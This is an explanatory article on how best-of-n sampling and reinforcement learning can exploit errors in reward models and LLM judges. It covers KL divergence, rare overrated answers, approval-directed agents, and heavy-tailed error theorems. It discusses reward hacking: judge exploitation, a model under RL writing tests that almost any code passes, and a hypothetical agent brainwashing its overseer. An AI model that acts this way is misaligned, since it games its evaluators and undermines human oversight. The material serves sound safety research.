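# Selection pressure versus evaluator capability in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

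## How selection works and how its strength is measured

Developers often improve a language model's answers by scoring them and favouring the ones that score well. The two common ways of doing this are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In both, an answer can win because it is good or because the scorer misjudged it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* opens with the adage that gives this hazard its name: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

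One proposed safeguard is to use a scorer as capable as the model it scores, but researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. The question matters most when there is no answer key, such as when a language model must judge whether people would approve of an answer after careful reflection.

### Policy, evaluator, proxy score and true quality

Suppose a magazine prints one recipe a month. A cook submits recipes, an editor reads each one and marks it out of ten without cooking it, and the magazine prints the recipe with the highest mark. Readers care about how the finished dish tastes. In machine learning terms, the cook is the policy (the model whose answers are up for selection), the editor is the evaluator, the editor's mark is the proxy score, and the taste of the dish is the true quality.

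The editor sometimes overlooks a tablespoon of salt where a teaspoon belongs and gives a bad recipe a nine. If the magazine prints the recipe because of that nine, the process has exploited the editor's error, even if nobody intended it. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer that only retains high-scoring outputs can concentrate on an evaluator's weakness without representing it. Wahi also calls true reward an idealization. Researchers who want to measure it use a stand-in, such as the answer key to a set of maths problems.

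One of the two most common kinds of evaluator for language models is the reward model, a language model modified to output a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how reward models are usually built. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers replace the final layer of a pretrained model with one that gives a single score, then train the model until differences in score predict people's choices. Under the standard statistical model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's, so if A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

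A judge, by contrast, is an ordinary language model with a prompt. The judges that Wang (2026) tests in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* receive a maths problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and must reply Yes or No to whether the solution's final answer is correct. The score depends on how strongly the judge favours Yes over No, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

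### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler procedure. The policy produces n answers independently, the evaluator scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy. Only the ranking matters, so an evaluator that scored every answer five points too high would lead to the same choice.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives exactly how best-of-n changes each answer's probability when scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur. Best-of-n multiplies the answer's original probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the answer's score quantile, the share of the policy's ordinary answers that score lower. With n = 16, the top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer of median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and only answers in about the top 17% become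 more likely. For any n, no answer's probability increases by more than a factor of n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid typically comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse. Best-of-n likewise picks the answer with the highest estimate, and a larger n gives the evaluator more chances to overestimate one.

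Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. In each step of Wang's small experiments, the policy answers 8 grade-school maths problems, 8 times each, and the judge scores all 64 answers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average score for the same problem from each score and divides the result by the spread of that problem's scores. It then adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The next step begins with the adjusted policy. Wang's runs last 150 to 250 steps, or 9,600 to 16,000 scored answers. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) are also small, at 300 steps with 8 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 76,800 scored answers.

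Repeated selection matters more than the number of samples. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, whereas in reinforcement learning each step modifies the policy that the previous step produced, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If a kind of answer that the policy initially gave once in ten thousand tries turns up and scores well, it becomes a little more common, so it turns up more often and can eventually become routine.

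### Measuring the pressure with KL divergence

Selection pressure needs a number. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized distribution of answers π and the original one π₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The essay *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* interprets these units as amounts of evidence. An observation that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another gives one bit of evidence for the first. The KL divergence in bits is therefore the average evidence, per answer drawn from the optimized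 policy, that the answer came from that policy and not from the original.

The measure is asymmetric. If a policy stops giving half of its former answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, its divergence from the original policy is one bit. In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite, because the original policy gives answers that the new one never gives.

Filtering by a fixed bar is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the system keeps sampling until an answer clears a bar that a share w of ordinary answers clear. The KL divergence is then ln(1/w), so accepting only the top sixteenth costs 2.77 nats, or exactly 4 bits. Best-of-16 is looser than that, since the best of 16 draws sometimes falls below the top sixteenth. Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier n·u^(n−1) over the winning answers gives ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u, and among winners that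 average is −1/n. Hence the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Fixed bar with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.6 | top 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | top 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | top 1 in 22,000 |

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 nats. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence, though KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

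Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had used as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Real prompts with few plausible answers behave similarly, and one example they tested is "What is the capital of France?"

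*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the conditions for equality: infinitely many possible answers, a different score for each, and a continuous, strictly increasing distribution of scores. No real language model meets these conditions exactly, but the formula is close when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is normal for long answers and moderate n. Tied scores also lower the true figure below the bound. If an evaluator only accepts or rejects, accepts half of all answers, and the system breaks ties at random, the true figure cannot exceed one bit for any n, because every accepted answer gets the same score.

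### The KL penalty and its optimum

The same quantity serves as a brake. A policy in training may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, as Liu and colleagues explain, so developers commonly subtract a charge for the distance travelled. Training then aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r(y) is the proxy score and β sets the price of each nat. This objective has an exact solution:

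$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), then divides by Z, the sum of all those products, so that the probabilities add up to one.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective and rearranging shows that any policy π achieves exactly β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. Physicists know the solution as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that people working on language models largely rediscovered it.

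With β = 1, a two-point lead in score multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by e² ≈ 7.4. Halving β raises the factor to about 55. Suppose one answer starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 14β above all the others, which share the same score. It ends up with slightly more than half of the total probability. The penalty restrains increases in the probability of rare answers, but a high enough score can overcome it, whether the score is deserved or mistaken.

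Best-of-n fits the same template, since the solution yields the multiplier n·u^(n−1) when the score is ln u and β is 1/(n−1). But best-of-n responds to an answer's rank, while the penalized optimum responds to the size of its score, so an extreme score counts for more under the penalized optimum. Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z sums over every possible answer, so training only approximates π*. Some experiments omit the penalty, including those in Wang and *Which Loopholes Get Found*.

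### Measuring the evaluator's errors

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not how good the evaluator is. For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers assess the evaluator with measures borrowed from diagnostic testing. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and the true positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts.

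Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the evaluator accepts 48 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 25%. The overall acceptance rate is 58%, close to the policy's accuracy of 60%, so comparing only these two figures would make the evaluator look nearly perfect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tracks acceptance rate minus accuracy, which it calls the judge–truth gap. This gap can be near zero when false positives and false negatives cancel out, and it widens if training increases the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found* measures exploitation rate as the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, which would be 10% here, so its rates can't be compared directly with other papers' false positive rates.

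A false positive rate depends on the score an answer needs for the evaluator to accept it. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the evaluator does no better than chance. Both measures depend on the answers being scored as well as on the evaluator. One of Wang's judges, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had an AUC of 0.740 on a weaker policy's answers and 0.677 on a stronger policy's, before any training against the judge.

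### Three meanings of "as capable as the policy"

In the strictest kind of match, the evaluator and the policy are the same model. In the self-play experiments by Zhou, one model writes candidate answers, judges them without an answer key, and then trains on its own verdicts, so the policy and evaluator have the same knowledge and gaps. If a frozen copy serves as the judge, the match is exact only at the start, because training changes the policy but not the copy.

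A looser meaning is equal accuracy, where the evaluator and the policy get the same share of problems right when each tries to solve them. An even looser meaning is equal size, counted in parameters (the adjustable weights of the model). Size is easy to look up, but size alone is a poor measure of skill because models of the same size differ in their training.

Wang's measurements show that an evaluator can match the policy in both of the looser senses, size and problem-solving accuracy, and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The stronger policy has 1.5 billion parameters and solved 61% of 200 test problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is the same size and solved 60.5%, but as a judge it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about two times in three (AUC 0.677). At a threshold that accepted 80% of right answers, it also accepted 55% of wrong ones. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.39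 times the policy's parameters, solved 58.5% of the problems but was a slightly better judge, with an AUC of 0.702. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.873 on answers from the same policy.

Not every meaning of equal capability applies in every setting. A reward model outputs a score rather than an answer, so it has no solving accuracy to compare with the policy's. Gao and colleagues describe their reward models by size, which ranges from 3 million to 3 billion parameters; the policy has 1.2 billion in most runs. Comparing accuracy also requires an answer key. When the task is to judge what people would approve of on reflection, there is no key for marking the evaluator's answers or the policy's, so a claim that the two are equally capable has to rest on their being the same model, on their size, or on their results on another task that has an answer key.

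## The argument that rare evaluation errors get found

An evaluator that matched the policy in every sense developers can measure would still make mistakes. Several AI safety researchers argue that enough selection will find those mistakes, however rare they are. Their argument has four premises:

1. The evaluator gives too high a score to some of the answers that the policy can produce.
2. Some of these overrated answers score higher than every good answer.
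3. Selection favours a high score whatever the reason for it.
4. An evaluator as capable as the policy makes such errors less often, but still makes some.

If the first three hold, the chance of selecting an error grows with selection pressure. If the fourth also holds, equal capability lowers that chance at the start but does not stop it from growing.

Premise 2 demands more than it may seem, because only an error that outscores every good answer keeps becoming more likely as n grows. Suppose an overrated answer scores better than 99.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, and only good answers score higher. By the formula n·u^(n−1), best-of-1,000 makes it 368 times as likely as it was. Best-of-10,000 makes it less than half as likely as it was without selection, because about ten of the 10,000 answers will be good ones that beat it. An error like this does the most harm at moderate n and less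 as n grows further.

### An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the policy's answers to a prompt contains an error, and that the evaluator scores these answers above every good one. Best-of-n then returns a flawed answer whenever at least one appears among the n samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. The last column of the table gives the same chance for a better evaluator that overrates only one answer in 100,000.

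| Samples (n) | Error in 1 of 10,000 answers | Error in 1 of 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the error rate falls by a factor of ten, taking ten times as many samples brings the risk back to where it was. Even at n = 16, where the risk is small, it is sixteen times the rate without selection. Over a million prompts of this kind, the system would return about 1,600 errors instead of 100.

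Reinforcement learning can go further and make the error the policy's usual answer. Moving the policy entirely onto answers that contain the error requires a KL divergence from the original policy of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (13.3 bits), slightly less than the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reports for reinforcement learning. Raising the error's probability to one half requires 3.9 nats, and raising it to one tenth requires only 0.6. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats but returns the error less than a tenth of the time, because most of its divergence comes from choosing among good answers. With the better evaluator, the full move requires 11.5 nats instead of 9.2.

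All of this assumes that the error exists and outscores every good answer. Whether real errors do so depends on the distribution of an evaluator's error sizes, especially how common very large errors are.

### Selection without insight

This arithmetic does not depend on the policy detecting the evaluator's error. Suppose a training run like Wang's produces a group of 8 answers. Seven score 0.5, and the eighth, a flawed answer that the evaluator overrates, scores 0.9. GRPO's rescaling gives the flawed answer a value of roughly 2.5 and each of the others about −0.4, so answers like the flawed one become more likely. A correct answer that scored 0.9 would have had the same effect.

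At 64 answers per step, an error with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each answer first appears after about 156 steps on average, around the length of Wang's shorter runs. At the 256 answers per step used in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, it first appears after about 39 steps.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI makes the same point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay argues that the "adversary" exploiting a model may just be stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Its main evidence that highly capable systems can have exploitable errors comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for the program KataGo with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

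More search helped KataGo against one attack but not another. An early opponent won 99% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions. A later opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. These results support premise 4 better than premise 2. They show that a very strong system can have deep blind spots, but because KataGo plays moves rather than grading answers, they do not show that answers exploiting a judge's blind spots score higher than good work.

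### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, proposed building agents entirely around predictions of what people would approve of, where there is no answer key. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

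Hugh seldom has to rate an action himself. Arthur predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if asked how good the action is and allowed a few hours to decide. The imagined Hugh may also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. In the simplest version, a program considers every available action and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. This amounts to best-of-n selection, where n is the number of available actions.

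Christiano relates the idea to indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. An overseer who rates single actions can start out much less capable than one who evaluates outcomes directly, because the latter would have to be able to judge the entire future of the universe. Christiano plans to make the overseer and agent more capable in parallel, so his approach relies on something close to the match in capability that is insufficient according to premise 4.

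Christiano expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do lacklustre work and people would soon notice. Arbital's *Act based agents*, where Christiano discusses a wider family of such designs, adds that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of it killing its user, so a very bad outcome would require a badly mistaken model of the overseer. This argument partly denies premise 2, since it accepts that some actions may be overrated but not that the worst ones are. It is less reassuring about an action chosen for scoring highest among a great many than about a typical action, because selection favours the cases where the model of the overseer is badly mistaken.

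Christiano concedes that Hugh might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that a simple agent that maximized his approval might find and take that action. Christiano's remedy is to apply the same rule inside the agent, Arthur. Arthur would perform each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his blind spots. Premise 3 would then be false, because whether a high rating counted would depend on how the agent arrived at it. But a search can find a blind spot by accident, even if no single step looks like an attempt to find one. Christiano wrote that whether an agent with no internal goal-directed behaviour is feasible is probably the most important open question about the proposal.

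Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends the basic idea but rejects the training schemes that Christiano built around it. He borrows an argument from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes a person's future verdict has a reason to brainwash that person. If the agent instead submits each plan to the person's present judgement, a plan to brainwash them scores badly because they haven't been brainwashed yet. Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. A man who admires an honest friend may badly want the friend's good opinion but refuse to win it by deceit, because he imagines the friend disapproving of the plan.

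Byrnes lists two unsolved problems with having a person judge an agent's plans in advance. The agent would consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person to inspect, so a learned model has to replace the person, and its judgments may differ from theirs. The person may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan at all, for example when the agent is inventing a technology in terms no human has heard of. Byrnes writes that he does not know whether either problem has a solution. Judging plans in advance removes a reason for the agent to tamper with the judge, but the agent can still choose a plan that the judge already overrates.

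Experiments on a related training method support the same conclusion. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained models on an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each step would be later, ignoring what actually happened after the step. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that almost any code could pass. With the new method, the measured reward was lower, but the code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

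The method blocks strategies that need two or more steps to succeed. It does not block a single overrated answer, such as a flattering reply that wins a high rating, which is the kind of answer the rare-error argument is about. The model also still has an incentive to persuade the rater that an action will turn out well.

### Turner and FAR.AI on judges as targets

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to build an agent that aims to win a judge's approval. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school, and compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. The two behave alike at first. As the second child grows smarter, he notices that his mother rates him a little higher when he spends time near a gym teacher she has a crush on, so he works a little less and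 visits the gym more. If he were much smarter, he would find much larger mistakes in her judgement.

The second child does not have to interfere with his mother's mind. Turner stresses that the grader need not even exist. It could be a prediction of how Albert Einstein would rate a plan after long thought, and the agent would still search for plans that Einstein would overrate. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that nobody will train one that is secure even when it is reasonably smarter than the agent. These figures do not come from measurements.

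Turner applies the argument to approval-directed agents and to any form of indirect normativity in which an AI optimizes the ratings of an idealized judge. He exempts an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic group of designers would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself off, because it never searches for a high rating. He also expects little trouble when there are few possible actions. Ten decisions with 100 options each make 10^20 possible plans, while an agent that rates one decision at a time compares only 100 options at a time. But if one action can be three paragraphs of English, the number of options is enormous again.

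Turner objects to agents whose main or only goal is a high grade. He does not object to using a grader's scores as rewards in training, because a model that received high grades need not end up pursuing them. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can favour overrated answers whatever the policy's goals, so the rare-error argument applies to ordinary training runs that his objection does not cover.

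Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use helper models to train or check it. In its essay, FAR.AI expects these helpers to be exploitable by default. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a reward model, where exploiting the helper earns reward directly, and for scalable oversight, a group of methods in which AI systems help people judge work too hard to judge alone. It rates the risk as lower for tools that only audit a finished model, and for training by imitation, where the model gains nothing by fooling anyone.

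The ratings are subjective, as are FAR.AI's probability estimates for when researchers will make AI systems robust to such attacks: 20% before AI transforms the world, 45% afterwards and 35% never. FAR.AI sets a low bar for robustness, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

### Objections and replies

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. If this holds in general, an evaluator as capable as the producer has more ability than it needs and may make no errors that matter, which would make premise 4 false. Turner replies that this comparison assumes the producer ignores the checker. Checking becomes harder when a process shapes its answers to pass a particular check, and he sees no reason why this should change as the producer and checker both become more capable.

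The advantage also depends on the subject. A commenter on Byrnes's post contrasts mathematics, where checking is definitely easier, with philosophy and long-term strategy, where outsiders find it much harder to judge the work. Predicting what people would approve of on reflection seems more like philosophy. Wang's results with a judge of equal problem-solving accuracy show that the advantage isn't automatic even in mathematics.

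Measurement can partly answer how much it helps for an evaluator to be as capable as the model it evaluates. FAR.AI proposed plotting resistance to attack against model size, as researchers already do for general capability. If resistance improves more slowly than capability, a matched evaluator becomes easier to exploit with each generation, and if it improves faster, the gap closes. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no quantitative laws relating resistance to model size.

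Premise 1 fails for some very simple evaluators. A grader that gives a point only for one exact sequence of actions cannot overrate a bad plan, as Turner conceded to a critic. FAR.AI mentions noughts and crosses, where a program can work through every continuation and never err. But the first grader rewards only what its designer already wrote down, and the second depends on a game small enough to search completely. People want an evaluator of human approval so that it can judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

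Turner's critics also disputed premise 2, arguing that an evaluator can make mistakes and still be safe as long as the policy cannot reach a mistake that outscores good answers. A capable evaluator could read the policy's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and give a low score to any plan that involves probing the evaluator for weaknesses. The arithmetic supports the critics when the overrated answers are improbable enough. If an overrated answer starts with a probability of one in 10^30, no feasible number of samples will produce it, and moving the policy onto it would require a KL divergence of 69 nats. Reinforcement learning may still reach it if a chain of slightly overrated answers leads to the badly overrated one, since each step makes the next more likely.

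A ceiling on the score also weakens premise 2. Take the earlier accept-or-reject evaluator, with its true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 25%, and a problem that the policy gets right 60% of the time. With random tie-breaking, best-of-n returns a wrong answer 40% of the time when n is 1 and about 17% of the time when n is large. More samples never raise the error rate, because a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one. Turner suspected that, with bounded grades, many bad plans would also receive the top grade. That would make the error rate level off at a higher value, but it would still not keep growing with n.

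Byrnes, in a reply to Turner, argued that the case against graders applies only to simple ones that nobody updates and that face a vast range of unusual plans. If people keep correcting the evaluator, they remove its errors as the policy finds them, so premise 1 stops being true of any particular error soon after selection begins to favour it. FAR.AI agrees that correction during training is a major advantage, provided that the people correcting the evaluator don't fall for the exploit themselves and that they act before the policy has learned to rely on it. The first condition is hard to meet when the question is what people would approve of on reflection, because an answer that misleads the evaluator may also mislead the people correcting it.

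Another reply is to accept all four premises but reject the lesson Turner draws from them. Turner would rather build agents that hold the right values themselves, like the child who cares about working hard. Byrnes and other commenters answered that someone has to instil those values, and that this only moves the error elsewhere. Suppose a trainer wants an agent that makes diamonds but rewards it for a picture of diamonds, mistaking the picture for real ones. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its ability, which looks like an exploit to the trainer even though the agent is acting on its values.

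Turner answered that such an agent can make mistakes but does not look for flaws in its own judgement, and that its values need not be perfect for the results to be good. The critics maintained that a capable agent pursues slightly wrong values just as hard as right ones. They added that a developer would still need reliable ways to evaluate the agent during training, to notice whether it was acquiring the wrong values.

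## What probability theory says about stronger selection

The rare-error argument applies when a flawed answer outscores every good one. Many evaluators instead make a modest error on every answer, and stronger selection can then keep improving the result. Whether it does depends on how large the errors are among the highest-scoring answers and whether they favour bad answers over good ones.

### Small errors on every answer

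Suppose the proxy score S is the true quality V plus an error X. Quality and error both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero, and the error is independent of quality, so the evaluator is as likely to overrate a good answer as a bad one. The expected quality of an answer that scores s is then a fixed fraction of s:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,s$$

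Here σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of quality and error. If they are equal, the fraction is one half. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so the formula also holds for the selected sample.

The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winning score therefore averages about 4.6, and the winner's quality about 2.3.

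| n | Expected score | Expected quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The winner's curse is present at every n, and the overestimate and the quality of the selected sample both grow without limit, at the same rate. The evaluator's error wastes samples, since a perfect evaluator would need only about 56 draws to reach the quality of 2.3 that this one reaches with 1,000. With 1,000 draws, an evaluator with errors half as large would reach 2.9, and one with errors three times as large would reach 1.0. In this model, selection improves quality more when the evaluator is more capable, but it is never harmful, even when the evaluator is poor.

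A constant error does no damage, as Wahi points out, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It also drops out of reinforcement learning, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, and in the penalized optimum the constant cancels against the normalizer Z.

### Why only the top of the ranking matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition for when selection hurts. Line up the policy's ordinary answers from the lowest score to the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at score quantile u. The expected quality of the best-of-n answer is

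$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

The winner's expected quality is an average of Q weighted by n·u^(n−1). At n = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring answers are worse on average over some range of scores. In the normal model, Q rises over the whole range, so expected quality rises with n.

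AUC is a poor guide to this risk. It averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so an evaluator that fails only on the 1% of answers it scores highest loses very little AUC. But best-of-64 would pick an answer from that 1% about half the time.

### Heavy tails and light tails

The best-known results concern how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. In a light-tailed distribution, that chance shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve.

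The normal distribution is light-tailed. A value 3 standard deviations above average occurs about once in 740 draws, and a value 6 above about once in a billion. By contrast, under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, a value above 10 occurs once in 1,000 draws and a value above 20 once in 8,000, so doubling the threshold makes such values only eight times rarer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove six theorems about what these tails do to selection:

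1. If scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, some other distribution of scores has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes.
2. If a quantity is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits its average, and any gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.
3. Theorem 1 carries over to language models, which write an answer one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. Some policy achieves the high average at almost no divergence.
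4. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches unlimited true quality as the penalty's price β falls to zero.
5. Suppose the system instead accepts any answer that scores above a bar. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the bar eventually brings average quality back to that of the original policy.
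6. If the error is independent and its tail thins faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then raising the bar increases average quality without limit.

Theorems 2 and 3 together imply that when quality is light-tailed and errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are policies whose score grows without limit while their true quality ends up no higher than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The term means that optimization fails to improve quality, not that quality falls below its original level.

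The proof of Theorem 1 is short. Pick a high score t and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t. Those answers score at least t each, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. The cost is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(S>t)}$$

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and we want to add 100 points to the average. With t = 1,000, one answer in ten has to score above t, and the divergence is about 1.7 nats. With t = 1,000,000, only one answer in 10,000 has to, and the divergence is 0.003 nats. With t = 1,000,000,000, it is about 0.000005 nats. The logarithm in the divergence grows as the extreme answers become rarer, but the share of them needed, c/t, shrinks much faster. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t), adding 100 points this way would produce a divergence of about 100 nats however large t was,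 because the logarithm would grow in proportion to t.

These theorems show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the details of training, and that the problem cannot occur if the score is bounded or light-tailed. A judge that scores between 0 and 1, like Wang's, cannot produce a heavy-tailed score. But compressing an existing reward model's scores into that range doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, because the answers stay in the same order.

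Best-of-n has a different safeguard, because it never multiplies an answer's probability by more than n. In the example with t = 1,000,000, answers above the bar start with a probability of one in 10^18, and raising that to one in 10,000 would take at least 10^14 samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), the expected winning score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples roughly quadruples that limit. The result does not cover power laws, which have heavier tails, and a limit on the score does not by itself protect quality.

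In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew up to 65,536 samples at a time, usually giving quality twice the standard deviation of the error, so that score and quality had a correlation of about 0.89 on ordinary answers. With normal errors, quality kept rising as the number of samples grew. With heavy-tailed errors from lognormal or Student's t distributions, quality rose and then began to fall, with the decline starting at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six combinations. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never produced a noticeable improvement. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) recommends strong selection when tails are light and caution when they are heavy.

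The Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, lies between these cases, and Theorem 6 excludes it. Gui and colleagues show that it gives a different result from either case when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. As selection gets stronger, the quality of the selected output approaches the maximum if errors are normal and eventually returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, it levels off between the average and the maximum.

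Suppose answers are right or wrong equally often, and a right answer is worth one point more. If the evaluator's errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, the share of right answers among the top scorers plateaus at 1/(1 + e^(−1/b)) as selection gets stronger. That is 73% when b is 1, 88% when b is 0.5 and 98% when b is 0.25. In this case, a better evaluator raises the plateau, and more sampling never lowers the share of right answers.

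### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which kind of tail real evaluators have. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

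They also searched directly for strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points on average, far less than ordinary selection gains at the same divergence.

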